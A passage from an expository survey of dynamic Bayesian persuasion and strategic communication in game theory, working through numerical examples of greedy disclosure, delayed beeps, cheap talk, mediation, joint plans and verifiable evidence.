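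At a starting belief of 0.3, the buyer doesn't buy, so the seller must disclose some information to make a sale. It does best to split the belief into 0 and 0.5, which leads to a sale with probability 0.6. After a sale, the belief drifts from 0.5 to 0.4, and the same kind of split produces another sale with probability 0.8. After a week without a sale, the belief drifts from 0 to 0.15, and the probability of a sale is 0.3. The overall probability of a sale in the second week is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and it remains 0.6 in later weeks.

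| Policy | Sales in week 1 | Sales in week 2 | Sales in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One split into 0 and 0.5, then silence | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Full disclosure every week | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A new split into 0 and 0.5 every week | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The signaling rule changes with the buyer's belief. The seller always recommends a good batch. It recommends a bad one with probability 2/3 if it made a sale the week before, but only 3/17 if it didn't, because a buyer who has just heard that a batch was bad needs stronger evidence to buy.

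If the buyer's belief starts at 0.3, no policy can raise the chance of a purchase above 60% in any week. Both the drift and the seller's messages leave the average belief at 0.3, so the belief can be 0.5 or higher at most 60% of the time. The same argument gives a limit for other starting beliefs. If the belief starts at 0.9, the seller can say nothing for the first two weeks while it drifts to 0.6, and the buyer buys in both. In the third week the belief is 0.45, and the seller starts splitting it.

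### Beeps

*Beeps* (Ely 2017) studies an employer who knows when email reaches a worker's inbox and controls the computer's beep. The employer wants the worker to keep working, but the worker stops to check as soon as the probability of a waiting email rises above some threshold. Suppose emails arrive at random, once an hour on average, and the threshold is 1/2.

Without a beep, the probability that an email has arrived within t hours is 1 − e⁻ᵗ. The worker stops when this probability reaches 1/2, after ln 2 hours, or about 42 minutes. If the computer beeps as soon as an email arrives, silence means the inbox is empty, so the worker continues until the first email, which takes 60 minutes on average.

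The employer could also have each email trigger a beep with probability z. The worker then becomes suspicious more slowly than without beeps, and some emails arrive unnoticed. From Ely's formula, the average working time with these numbers is

[1 − (1/2)^(z/(1 − z))] / z hours.

This is close to 42 minutes when z is near 0 and close to 60 when z is near 1. It peaks at about 70 minutes when z is about 0.8.

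A delayed beep does much better. Suppose the computer beeps 42 minutes after the first email arrives. The worker learns nothing for the first 42 minutes, but after that, silence shows that the inbox was still empty 42 minutes ago, so the probability that an email has arrived since then is 1/2. The worker keeps working until the beep, which comes after 102 minutes on average.

| Beep | Average working time |
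|---|---|
| None | 42 minutes |
| Immediate | 60 minutes |
| Random, with the best probability | 70 minutes |
| Delayed by 42 minutes | 102 minutes |

A random beep sometimes interrupts a worker who would have kept working without any news. The delayed beep avoids this by revealing nothing until the belief reaches the threshold of 1/2. From then on, it releases just enough information to keep the belief at 1/2 unless a beep moves it to 1. The employer no longer needs to randomize but must still commit to the beep, because once an email has arrived, the employer would rather cancel it.

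Small changes to the problem can change the best schedule. In one of Ely's variants, the worker checks only when at least two emails are likely to be waiting. The beep comes some time after the second email arrives, but the delay has to shrink as the day goes on. This is because the worker grows more confident that one email is already there, so the probability of a second rises faster.

In another variant, the worker is 25% more productive when certain that the inbox is empty. The employer starts with messages that maintain this certainty for a while, then goes silent until the belief reaches the threshold, and finally returns to delayed beeps. Giving up a little secrecy early is worthwhile because the worker produces more while certain.

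### When looking only at today is enough

The seller's weekly splits and the delayed beep are both greedy policies. A greedy policy reveals the least information needed to get the highest possible payoff today. Its choice at each belief does not depend on the discount factor or on how the state changes.

Renault and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is always optimal when there are two states and the receiver either acts or doesn't. With more states, they study chains in which the state stays the same until a random shock replaces it with a new draw from a fixed distribution. The greedy policy is optimal if the receiver's initial belief equals that distribution. From any other initial belief, some optimal policy eventually becomes greedy, though it may not start that way.

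Their counterexample has three states. Suppose an investor gains 99 from investing in state 1, loses 1 in state 2 and loses 99 in state 3. The investor initially assigns probability 0.02 to state 1 and 0.98 to state 3. Each period, the state moves to state 2 with probability 1/2, and once there it never leaves.

To get the investor to invest immediately, a greedy sender needs one unit of probability on state 1 to offset each unit on state 3, so the investor invests with probability 0.04. Otherwise the investor learns that the state is 3 and never invests again. If the sender waits one period, half of the probability moves to state 2, where the investor loses only 1. The belief in state 1 falls to 0.01, but a 1% chance of gaining 99 offsets a 99% chance of losing 1, so the sender can get an investment with probability of about 0.5. With a discount factor of 1/2, waiting is worth at least three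 times as much as the greedy policy.

Greedy disclosure can also fail with only two states if the receiver has more than two actions. Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Persuasion with Two States*, solve the case in which a higher belief leads to a higher action and the sender gains from higher actions at a decreasing rate. Their solution applies when periods are very short, so that beliefs drift almost continuously.

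Suppose the buyer takes one machine when the belief is at least 0.5 and two when it is at least 0.8, while the belief drifts towards 0.3. The seller earns 1 from the first machine and 0.5 from the second. Above 0.8, the seller says nothing and lets the belief drift down. At 0.8, the seller starts disclosing information so that the belief either stays at 0.8 or drops to some cutoff between 0.5 and 0.8. From the cutoff, the seller lets the belief drift down to 0.5, then discloses information so that it either stays there or drops to 0.

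Between 0.5 and 0.8, splitting sometimes earns the seller the higher payoff from two machines, but it also brings the belief down to 0.5 sooner, in discounted time. Just below 0.8, the extra payoff is likely, so splitting is better. Just above 0.5, the extra payoff is unlikely, so the seller prefers silence, which delays the point at which it must start risking the sale of even one machine. When the belief is below its long-run level and drifting upwards, splitting gets it to the next threshold sooner and earns more on the way, so the greedy policy is optimal.

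### What patience is worth

A more patient sender puts more weight on later periods, when its earlier disclosures still constrain it. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, shows that when the receiver's initial belief is the chain's long-run distribution, the sender's value V therefore falls or stays the same as the discount factor δ rises.

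The proof uses a receiver who sometimes forgets every past message. Forgetting resets the receiver's belief to the long-run distribution, which restarts the problem. If the receiver forgets often, what the sender reveals now matters only briefly, as it does for an impatient sender. Shaiderman then adds an opponent who can erase the receiver's memory more often, and uses the resulting game to compare rates of forgetting and therefore discount factors.

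From other starting points, patience can help. Earlier work by Ehud Lehrer and Shaiderman found that certain averages of V over several starting beliefs never fall as δ rises. One is the average when the receiver knows the first state, which in the seller's problem is 0.3 × V(1) + 0.7 × V(0). A seller who cares only about the first week makes a sale only if the first batch is good, so the average is 0.3. It rises to about 0.43 at δ = 0.5 and 0.56 at δ = 0.9, and it approaches 0.6 as δ approaches 1. V(0.3) is 0.6 for every δ, so what the buyer knows at the start matters less to a more patient seller.

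If the effect of the chain's starting state eventually dies out and the chain does not move in a fixed cycle, V approaches the same limit from every starting belief as δ approaches 1. Shaiderman proves that the gap between V and this limit is at most of order (1 − δ) log(1/(1 − δ)). The known bound for zero-sum games with a fixed state is of order √(1 − δ), which shrinks more slowly. Both of Shaiderman's results also hold for zero-sum games with a changing state.

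### Future information as a reward

So far, the receiver has cared only about its current payoff. A receiver that also cares about later periods may choose an action that is worse for it now in order to keep receiving information. *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) gives the example of a leaker who promises a media outlet more leaks in return for slanted coverage.

In Ball's model, the state k is a number that changes over time. The receiver chooses an action a, also a number, and loses (a − k)², so it wants to match the state. The sender loses (a − k − β)², so it wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount β. The sender sees the receiver's actions and can stop providing information at any time.

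Consider two periods. The second state is k₂ = ρk₁ + ε, where ε is new uncertainty with variance σ². In the second period the sender reveals everything if the receiver obeyed in the first, and nothing if it didn't. Let h be the variance of k₁ that remains after the first message. A receiver that is cut off expects to lose ρ²h + σ² in the second period, so it will shift its first action away from its own best choice by an amount b as long as

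b² ≤ δ(ρ²h + σ²).

The sender wants a large shift, but it also wants the receiver to know the state, because an action based on poor information increases both players' losses. Suppose δ, ρ and σ are all 1, β is 4 and the variance of k₁ is initially 4. If the sender fully reveals k₁, it can demand a shift of 1, and its first-period loss is (4 − 1)² = 9. If it reveals only enough to reduce the variance to 3, it can demand a shift of 2, and its loss is (4 − 2)² + 3 = 7, which is the lowest it can achieve, compared with 16 without any threat.

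Even a receiver fully informed about the current state accepts some shift, because it does not yet know how the state will change. If the state moved predictably (σ = 0), the sender would lose all influence by revealing the state once.

In the full model, time is continuous and the game never ends. If β is small enough, the sender keeps the receiver fully informed from the start and gets exactly the action it wants. Otherwise, at each moment the sender reveals the exact value of the state at some earlier date, and the delay shrinks until it reaches zero. The receiver's shift shrinks as the delay does, then stays constant.

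The threat of losing access determines the size of the permanent shift. Let r be the discount rate and κ the persistence of the state, where a higher κ means that today's state tells the receiver more about later states. A fully informed receiver that loses access expects an average discounted loss of σ²/(r − 2κ), and the largest permanent shift is the square root of this loss, σ/√(r − 2κ). In one of Ball's examples, r = 3, κ = −0.5, σ = 2 and β = 3. The receiver is initially so uncertain that the sender can demand a shift of 3. The shift falls to 1 after about 0.27 units of time, when the delay disappears.

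If the sender knows several unrelated facts, it should reveal the least persistent ones first and hold back the most persistent. Not knowing a persistent fact hurts the receiver for longer, so the sender gets more obedience for each unit of uncertainty it leaves the receiver with.

These results depend on the sender being able to monitor the receiver. Otherwise, the receiver would always choose its own best action, and the sender would do best to reveal everything. When β is too large for the sender to get its ideal action, the sender doesn't need to threaten permanent silence. Ball shows that it can withhold information briefly after a deviation and then return to the best policy given what the receiver now believes. When β is smaller, the receiver prefers obeying to being cut off, and the sender may need to threaten permanent silence to get its ideal action.

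### Persuading the receiver to wait

Some receivers make only one irreversible decision, and the sender wants to influence when they make it. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) describes this problem for an online platform that earns money from advertisements. Users may leave once they get the most useful content, so the platform has reason to delay it, but they won't start using the platform unless they expect to get that content eventually.

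Suppose a regulator thinks a drug is dangerous with probability 0.6 and can recall it in either of two periods. Recalling a dangerous drug is worth 1 to the regulator, recalling a safe one is worth −1, and never recalling is worth 0. Payoffs in the second period count 0.9 times as much. The manufacturer wants to keep the drug on the market as long as possible. If the regulator expects no further information, it recalls the drug at once and gets an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

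The manufacturer could promise to run a test in the second period that exposes the drug with total probability 2/9 and never flags a safe drug. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2 to the regulator, so it is willing to wait. The drug stays on the market throughout the first period and stays there in the second with probability 7/9.

But once the second period arrives, the manufacturer prefers a slightly weaker test, which exposes the drug with probability 1/5 and otherwise leaves the regulator indifferent. That test is worth only 0.18 to the regulator in the first period, so the regulator will not wait if it expects the weaker test. Unless the manufacturer can commit to the stronger test, it has to run the weaker one immediately. The regulator then recalls the drug in the first period with probability 1/5.

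Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, study a longer version in which public news, such as reports of side effects, also arrives. If the sender can commit to future tests, it does best to promise full disclosure at a later date. Without commitment, a sender whose interests are far from the receiver's releases information in small amounts, which Orlov and colleagues call pipetting. The sender says nothing until the receiver is about to act, then runs a test that either reveals the truth and triggers the action or lowers the receiver's belief just enough to make it wait. On average, the receiver gains nothing from this information.

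The promise becomes credible when the two sides' interests are close enough. A manufacturer that would itself want to recall a drug with serious enough side effects has a reason to find out the truth once the public evidence is bad. The regulator can therefore wait for it to do so, and the outcome is the same as under commitment. When the two sides' interests conflict to an intermediate degree, the manufacturer may release information little by little at first, then stop for a while, and finally disclose everything. Orlov and colleagues suggest that drug companies may hire outside research organizations partly to commit themselves to later tests. Their model predicts that outsourced trials are more informative than in-house ones but come later.

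A sender that wants the receiver to act sooner has a harder time without commitment. Suppose a product manager wants headquarters to launch a product early. When headquarters is nearly ready, the manager is tempted to release some information that might speed up the decision. Headquarters expects this and waits for the information, which makes the manager want to release it even sooner. In equilibrium the manager discloses everything at once, and can end up worse off than with no information to disclose.

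### One release or many

When the state is fixed and the sender can commit, gradual disclosure is useful only through its effect on timing. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, return to the example of the prosecutor, who now values a long trial as well as a conviction. The jury dislikes waiting and gains nothing from the usual optimal investigation, so it would not sit through a longer trial for it. The prosecutor therefore has to reveal more and choose when to do so.

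One way to spread out the information is to look for an alibi. If the defendant is innocent, proof may turn up at any time, and the jury's belief in guilt rises until it does. Innocent defendants may therefore go free early, while convictions come at the end. This suits a prosecutor who values delay more when it ends in a conviction. A prosecutor who wants quick convictions should look for fingerprints instead. If the defendant is guilty, proof may then turn up at any time, and the jury's belief in guilt falls until it does.

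Chen and Liu (2026), in *Accelerator and Brake*, compare gradual and one-time disclosure when a supervisor knows how valuable a student's research project would be if it succeeded. The student decides when to give up, and the supervisor wants the student to stop neither too early nor too late. Gradual disclosure is better if the supervisor minds uncertainty about the stopping date less than the student does, because the supervisor can accept some uncertainty in return for a later stopping date on average. If the student minds it less, a single release is better. Chen and Liu compare these attitudes at each date using the curvature of the two sides' payoffs, so which method is better can change during the project.

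In their basic model, where both sides discount at the same rate, the supervisor needs to release information at most twice. Before its preferred stopping date, it may reveal with some probability that the project has low value. A student who does not get this bad news becomes more optimistic and continues. After the preferred date, the supervisor may reveal with some probability that the project has high value, and a student who does not hear this gives up. If the student is impatient enough, the supervisor may have to release the bad news gradually.

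Information can also come all at once at the end. In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2024) study an employer who chooses a worker's pay and feedback together. The worker first works without feedback, then gets full feedback and stops as soon as performance reaches a set level. Hiding information leads to more effort, but a worker who knows less is more expensive to motivate, so the employer withholds feedback for only part of the job.

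These studies reach different conclusions about commitment because they make different assumptions about what the sender can promise. Koh and colleagues find that the sender never has to commit for more than a moment at a time. It can disclose more along the way than a pure recommendation would, which makes the receiver better off if it stops early. Because the sender cannot take that information back, it then has to keep providing useful information to prevent the receiver from stopping. This result does not help the manufacturer in the two-period example, which cannot commit even one period ahead. It also does not cover Orlov and colleagues' model, in which public news keeps changing the receiver's reason to wait. Chen and Liu find that their supervisor needs lasting commitment if the student would otherwise stop too early, but not if the student would carry on for too long.

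### Senders who are still learning

A sender that does not yet know the state may also wait because it might design a better message later. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, a sender gradually learns the quality of a product and wants receivers to adopt it. Depending on the case, the sender may do best to follow the greedy policy or to stay silent at first and later use what it has learned.

Suppose a buyer will use a product in any period when its expected value, net of the price, is at least 0. After an early trial, the seller knows whether this expected value is 0 or −1, and each is equally likely. In the next period, a second trial will show whether a product with an expected value of 0 is really worth 3 or −3, which are also equally likely. A product with an expected value of −1 stays at −1.

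A greedy seller recommends every product in the first group immediately. The buyer uses the product with probability 1/2 in every period. But if the seller doesn't recommend it, the buyer knows that its value is −1, and no later message can change the buyer's mind.

If the seller waits, it makes no sales in the first period. In the second, it can recommend every product worth 3, every product worth −1 and a third of those worth −3. Recommended products are then worth 0 on average, and the seller recommends a product with probability 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/12 = 5/6. Without discounting, the greedy policy produces more sales over two periods (1 against 5/6), but waiting produces more over three (5/3 against 3/2). Waiting lets the seller use the best products to help sell mediocre ones, while leaving out most of those that turn out to be very bad.

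## Checking whether the rule holds without full commitment

Most of the rules so far work only if the sender follows them after learning its type. If nothing binds the sender to do so, we have to check whether it would still want to.

### The incentive test

Suppose the receiver expects the rule x(s | k) and responds to message s with α_s, which may be one action or a random choice between several. Let w(k, α_s) be type k's expected payoff from that response. The rule is incentive compatible if, whenever type k sends s with positive probability,

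w(k, α_s) ≥ w(k, α_r) for every message r.

If a type sends both s and r, this has to hold in both directions, so the type must be indifferent between them.

The test has four steps.

1. Work out the receiver's belief after each message.
2. Find the receiver's best actions at each belief. If two are equally good, the receiver may choose between them with any probabilities.
3. Calculate what each type would get from every message, including those the rule tells it not to send.
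4. Check that each type sends only messages that give it its highest payoff.

The machine seller's rule from the first section fails because a seller with a bad machine would always rather recommend it. After a recommendation, the buyer is indifferent between buying and not buying, so the buyer could buy less often. But the seller becomes indifferent only if the buyer never buys, and then the seller earns nothing from the rule.

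### One sender, four kinds of communication

Forges compares four kinds of communication using an example from *The value of mediated communication* (Salamanca, 2021). We can think of the sender as a job candidate who is suited either to fieldwork or to office work. The candidate knows which, but the employer thinks the chance that the candidate is suited to fieldwork is 2/5. The employer chooses one of four jobs, and the candidate's payoff depends only on the job.

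| Job | Candidate's payoff | Employer's payoff, field type | Employer's payoff, office type | Best for the employer when its belief in the field type is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 to 1/4 |
| Mostly office | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| Mostly field | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| Field | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3/4 to 1 |

If the candidate stays silent, the employer chooses mostly office work. The candidate gets 0, and the employer gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6.

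Now suppose the candidate can talk but cannot prove anything. A field type always says "field". An office type says "field" with probability 2/3 and "office" with probability 1/3. After "field", the employer assigns probability 1/2 to each type, so it is indifferent between the two mixed jobs. It chooses mostly field work with probability 2/3 and mostly office work with probability 1/3, which gives the candidate an expected payoff of 2/3 × 3 = 2. After "office", the employer knows the type and chooses office work, which also gives the candidate 2. Both types are indifferent between the messages, so the rule passes the test.

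A mediator, such as a recruitment agency, can do better. The candidate reports their type to the mediator, which cannot verify the report but has committed to a rule for recommending jobs.

| Report | Office | Mostly field | Field | Candidate's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Field" | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| "Office" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2.5 |

The incentive test now applies to the candidate's reports. Either report gives the candidate 2.5, so neither type gains by lying. The employer must also be willing to follow the recommendations. When the recommendation is "mostly field", the two types are equally likely (0.4 × 3/4 = 0.6 × 1/2), so the employer assigns each a probability of 1/2 and has no better job to offer. The other two recommendations reveal the type.

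Finally, suppose the candidate can commit to a reliable test before learning their type. The best test uses the same probabilities as the cheap-talk rule and produces the same beliefs, 1/2 and 0. But the employer can choose mostly field work every time the result is "field", so the candidate gets 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. This rule would fail if the candidate sent the messages themselves, because an office type would get 3 from "field" and only 2 from "office", and so would never say "office".

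| Communication | Candidate's payoff | Employer's payoff | Would the candidate follow the rule after learning its type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Cheap talk | 2 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Mediator | 2.5 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Commitment | 2.8 | 3.8 | No |

Cheap talk and commitment use the same signaling rule here, so the candidate's extra 0.8 comes entirely from how the employer breaks a tie. Under cheap talk, the employer has to choose the job the candidate dislikes often enough that an office type is willing to say "office". The employer does best with the mediator, whose recommendations reveal the type 40% of the time, compared with 20% under cheap talk or commitment.

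### The most that cheap talk can achieve

The candidate's preferences over jobs do not depend on their type, so every message they use must lead to the same payoff. Otherwise, both types would switch to the message with the highest payoff. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) states the resulting test. Such a sender can get a payoff of z through cheap talk if, at every posterior their messages produce, the receiver has a best response that gives the sender exactly z.

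Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid found a way to read the highest such payoff from a graph. As *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) summarizes their result, it is the quasi-concave envelope of v, the lowest quasi-concave function that is nowhere below v. With two states, a quasi-concave function never rises again once it has fallen. We therefore get the envelope by filling each dip in v up to the level of its lower side. At a prior of p, its height is the smaller of two numbers:

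- the highest value of v at beliefs from 0 to p, and
- the highest value of v at beliefs from p to 1.

The sender cannot get more than the envelope's value at the prior, because its messages must produce at least one belief no higher than the prior and one no lower. It can get that value because v is at least that high somewhere on each side of the prior. If v jumps past the required payoff at some belief, the receiver is indifferent there and can mix its actions to give the sender exactly that payoff.

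For the candidate, the highest payoff is 2 at beliefs up to 2/5 and 3 at beliefs above that, so cheap talk gives 2. Concavification instead replaces the dip with a sloping line whose height at the prior is 2.8. The machine seller's v never falls, so the seller gains nothing from cheap talk.

Forges reports that further rounds of talk cannot raise the best payoff available to a sender whose preferences are the same for every type. Lipnowski and Ravid found that the extra rounds can still help the receiver.

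### What a mediator can and cannot add

Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, express the mediator's incentive test in terms of beliefs. Suppose there are two types with the same preferences. Let q_s be the receiver's belief in the first type after message s, and v_s the sender's payoff. The first type's report leads to message s with probability λ_s q_s / p, and the second type's with probability λ_s (1 − q_s) / (1 − p). The two reports therefore have the same expected payoff if

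Σ_s λ_s q_s v_s / p = Σ_s λ_s (1 − q_s) v_s / (1 − p),

which simplifies to E[qv] = p E[v]. In other words, the covariance between beliefs and payoffs must be zero. Cheap talk has to meet the stricter condition that payoffs do not vary at all, while commitment has no incentive condition to meet.

In the job example, the mediator's rule gives E[qv] = 1 and p E[v] = 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so the covariance is zero. Under the commitment rule, the covariance is 1.2 − 0.4 × 2.8 = 0.08. A positive covariance means that payoffs tend to be higher when belief in the field type is higher, so an office type would want to pass as a field type.

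Corrao and Dai prove that a mediator can match the commitment payoff only if cheap talk can too. If the sender's payoff v_s under a mediated rule varies between messages, a committed sender can multiply the probability of each message by 1 + ε(v_s − E[v]), for some small positive ε. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the average belief is still p because the covariance between payoff and belief is zero. This change raises the sender's expected payoff by ε times the variance of v, so the mediated rule was not the best rule under commitment.

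Mediation improves on cheap talk when a favorable belief lies near the prior and an unfavorable one lies farther away in the same direction. In the job example, the candidate's payoff is 3 at the belief 1/2 and 1 at the belief 1, while cheap talk gives 2. The mediator sometimes recommends full-time fieldwork, which makes the report "field" less attractive. The employer then no longer has to respond to a belief of 1/2 with the candidate's least preferred job.

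To find the best mediated rule, Salamanca concavifies an adjusted payoff function that includes the cost of keeping reports honest. For the job example, we can use

v(q) × [1 − 3.75(q − 0.4)].

Because every mediated rule has zero covariance, the adjustment averages to zero. The concavification of the adjusted function is a straight line from 5 at belief 0 to −1.25 at belief 1. Its value at the prior is 2.5, so no mediator can get the candidate more than 2.5.

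Forges proved in 1985 that private random signals can do the mediator's work. In the job example, a device that knows nothing about the candidate privately instructs both sides before they talk. It draws the instructions together, with these probabilities:

| | Employer answers "field" with mostly field work | Employer answers "field" with field work |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate tells the truth | 1/4 | 1/4 |
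| Candidate says "field" whatever its type | 1/2 | 0 |

The employer always answers "office" with office work. When the device tells the candidate to be truthful, the candidate expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2 from "field" and 2 from "office", so it is willing to obey. When the device tells it to say "field", the candidate gets 3, and the average is again 2.5. Forges points out that this suits players with privacy concerns, because the candidate does not have to report its type to the device.

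### Joint plans in repeated games

In a repeated game, players can also punish each other for breaking an agreement. In 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns studied joint plans, the simplest equilibria that rely on such punishment. The state is fixed, and only the sender knows it. Both players see each other's actions and care about their long-run average payoffs. The sender first uses its actions to send one message. The players then follow the sequence of actions agreed on for that message, so play reveals nothing more about the state.

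Renault gives three conditions for a joint plan to be an equilibrium.

- Each type k gets the same long-run payoff, φ(k), from every message it sends, and no other message would give it more.
- After each message, the receiver gets at least as much as it could secure if the sender used everything it knows to hold the receiver's payoff down.
- For every belief q, Σ_k q(k) φ(k) ≥ u(q), where u is the value of the average game if the receiver tries only to hold the sender's payoff down. The receiver can then use approachability to limit every type k to φ(k) at once, without knowing which type it faces.

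Suppose the seller of machines can include a spare part with each machine, which costs the seller 0.4 and is worth 1 to the buyer. Each week, the seller decides whether to include the part at the same time as the buyer decides whether to buy. If they played for only one week, the seller would leave the part out, so the buyer would not buy. Over repeated weeks, they can agree that the buyer will buy every week and the seller will include a part every third week. The buyer then breaks even, and the seller earns 1 − 0.4/3, or about 0.87 a week. The buyer stops buying if the seller leaves out a promised part, and the seller stops including parts if the buyer skips a week.

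Under this agreement the seller reveals nothing about the machine, and it would earn less by revealing whether the machine is good or bad. A buyer who knows the machine is bad needs a part every week to break even, which leaves the seller with 0.6. A seller with a good machine cannot earn more than 0.6 either, because if it could, a seller with a bad machine would claim to have a good one.

If the sender can only send messages, it cannot punish the receiver. Forges notes that joint plans then give the same payoffs as one round of cheap talk. The machine seller without spare parts therefore earns nothing, however often the game repeats.

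Sorin proved in 1983 that an equilibrium joint plan always exists with two states, and Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk extended this to any finite number of states in 1995. They showed that if the players cannot sustain nonrevealing play at the prior, some split of the prior leads to beliefs at which they can, while leaving each type indifferent between the messages it sends. Their proof needs tools from topology because the indifference conditions must hold for every type at once. The result does not extend to all games with more players, since Renault found that an equilibrium joint plan may not exist with two informed players, one uninformed player and three states.

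### Joint lotteries and Hart's characterization

Players may also want to choose at random between two agreements that they rank differently, but neither can trust the other to toss the coin. In a jointly controlled lottery, the players simultaneously choose between two actions, each with probability 1/2. If their choices match, they adopt the first agreement, and otherwise the second. As long as one player randomizes evenly, the probability of a match is 1/2 whatever the other does. Repeating the lottery produces other probabilities, such as 1/4 for two matches in a row.

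Hart (1982) proved in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* that players can reach every equilibrium payoff in these games by following a plan that alternates between signaling and lotteries.

| Step | Receiver's belief | Each type's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Signaling | Changes | Stays the same |
| Jointly controlled lottery | Stays the same | Changes |

The plan ends in nonrevealing play or gets ever closer to it. If a player visibly departs from the plan, the other punishes it.

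To see why equilibria have this structure, suppose the sender moves in the first half of each period and the receiver in the second. If a type might choose either of two actions, both must give it the same expected payoff. Otherwise the type would always choose the better one, and the receiver could not detect the change. In the second half, the receiver's move cannot change its belief, because the receiver does not know the state. So in each half-period, either the types' expected payoffs or the belief stays the same. Because the belief is a martingale, it eventually settles, and after that the sender reveals almost nothing.

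### Does Nash equilibrium imply commitment?

Hart's result is relevant to a disagreement mentioned in the first section. Kamenica and Gentzkow wrote that Nash equilibria "implicitly allow for commitment", and gave this as one reason why Aumann and Maschler's problem is mathematically analogous to theirs. Forges calls the remark disputable because the informed player knows its type and cannot commit to randomizing as a function of it, so its strategy has to satisfy incentive conditions.

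That is why each type has to be indifferent in Hart's signaling steps. These conditions can lower the sender's payoff. If the candidate and the employer in the job example repeated their game forever, and the employer learned only from the candidate's messages, the candidate could get at most 2 in any equilibrium, compared with 2.8 with commitment.

The incentive conditions hold automatically in Aumann and Maschler's zero-sum games. Even there, Forges says, the analogy covers only the proof that the sender can guarantee at least cav u, not the proof that the receiver can keep the sender from getting more.

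### Why a longer conversation can help every type

When preferences depend on the type, more rounds of talk can make every type of sender better off. Forges published examples in 1984. A five-job version of the hiring problem illustrates this. The prior is 1/2, and the employer's best job changes at beliefs of 1/5, 3/8, 5/8 and 4/5.

| Job | Employer's belief in the field type | Field type's payoff | Office type's payoff |
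|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0 to 1/5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly office | 1/5 to 3/8 | 2 | 2 |
| Half and half | 3/8 to 5/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Mostly field | 5/8 to 4/5 | 3 | 3 |
| Field | 4/5 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The candidate would like to split the belief into 1/4 and 3/4, which lead to the two jobs it likes best. But in a single round, both types would send the message that leads to 3/4, because that message gives them 3 instead of 2. Checking every pair of beliefs shows that no single-round equilibrium gives a field type more than 5/3 or an office type more than 3/2.

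With three rounds, both types can get 2.

1. The candidate sends a message that moves the belief to 1/4 or 3/4.
2. If the belief is 1/4, the employer chooses mostly office work and both types get 2. If it is 3/4, the two hold a jointly controlled lottery with equal odds.
3. If the choices match, the employer chooses mostly field work and both types get 3. If they don't, the candidate announces its type, the employer chooses office work or fieldwork to suit it, and either type gets 1.

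The message that leads to 3/4 is now worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 to both types, the same as the other message. In the last round, neither type gains by lying, because the wrong job pays 0. The candidate could not run the lottery alone, because the candidate would always choose the outcome that pays 3. The employer could not replace the lottery by mixing between jobs, because at any single belief, every available mixture that lowers a field type's payoff from 3 to 2 lowers an office type's to 1.5.

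In 2003, Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart characterized the outcomes of unlimited talk before a single decision, using the same alternation of signals and lotteries. Some of these outcomes require a conversation without a deadline. In their "four frogs" example, a process moves around four points, stopping at each with probability 1/2 and otherwise going on to the next, so it takes two steps on average. In a conversation with this structure, a fixed last round could leave the players at a point they cannot sustain as an equilibrium, which would undermine the earlier rounds too. Forges built a game between a job candidate and an employer in which every type of candidate gains from talking without a deadline.

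Longer talk also helps in the standard model of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its action to match the state, and the sender wants the action to be higher than the state by b. According to Forges's survey, a single message cannot convey any information if b is above 1/4, but a conversation with several rounds can be informative for b up to about 0.35, and mediated talk can be informative for any b below 1/2. When b is at most 1/8, a short conversation achieves as much as a mediator.

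### Evidence and altered reports

Many senders are neither completely free nor completely bound. Some can leave things out but cannot lie. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a sender whose every message must be a true statement about the state, though it may be vague. The sender's preferences do not depend on its type. They prove that the sender can reach its commitment payoff if and only if some best rule meets two conditions:

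- the receiver's action in each state involves no randomness, and
- no type would get more by revealing itself.

The machine seller's rule fails the first condition because it treats identical bad machines differently. Both conditions hold in an example from the section on testing disclosure, where the best rule reveals only whether a state between 0 and 1 is above 0.4. Only a sender whose state is above 0.4 can truthfully claim that it is, so the sender gets its commitment payoff without being bound to the rule. Titova and Zhang show that evidence can always replace commitment in this way when the receiver has two actions and the state varies continuously.

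Other senders commission a report but may be able to tamper with it. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, show that the sender's payoff can drop suddenly as tampering becomes more likely. Suppose the prosecutor, who faces a prior of 0.3 and a judge who convicts at 0.5, can rewrite the report with probability m. The prosecutor will always use that chance to incriminate the defendant, so at least a share m of innocent defendants look guilty. The judge will convict as long as no more than 3/7 of innocent defendants look guilty. Up to m = 3/7, the prosecutor can make up for possible tampering by commissioning a stricter investigation, and the conviction rate stays at 60%. Above 3/7, even a perfect investigation cannot persuade the judge, and the rate falls to zero.

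### Senders who can secretly run more experiments

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits to one public experiment but may then run others in secret and show only the results it likes. The main example is drug companies. US law requires them to report all clinical trials, but only about 41% of the 4,209 trials due to be reported in 2018 and 2019 were reported on time.

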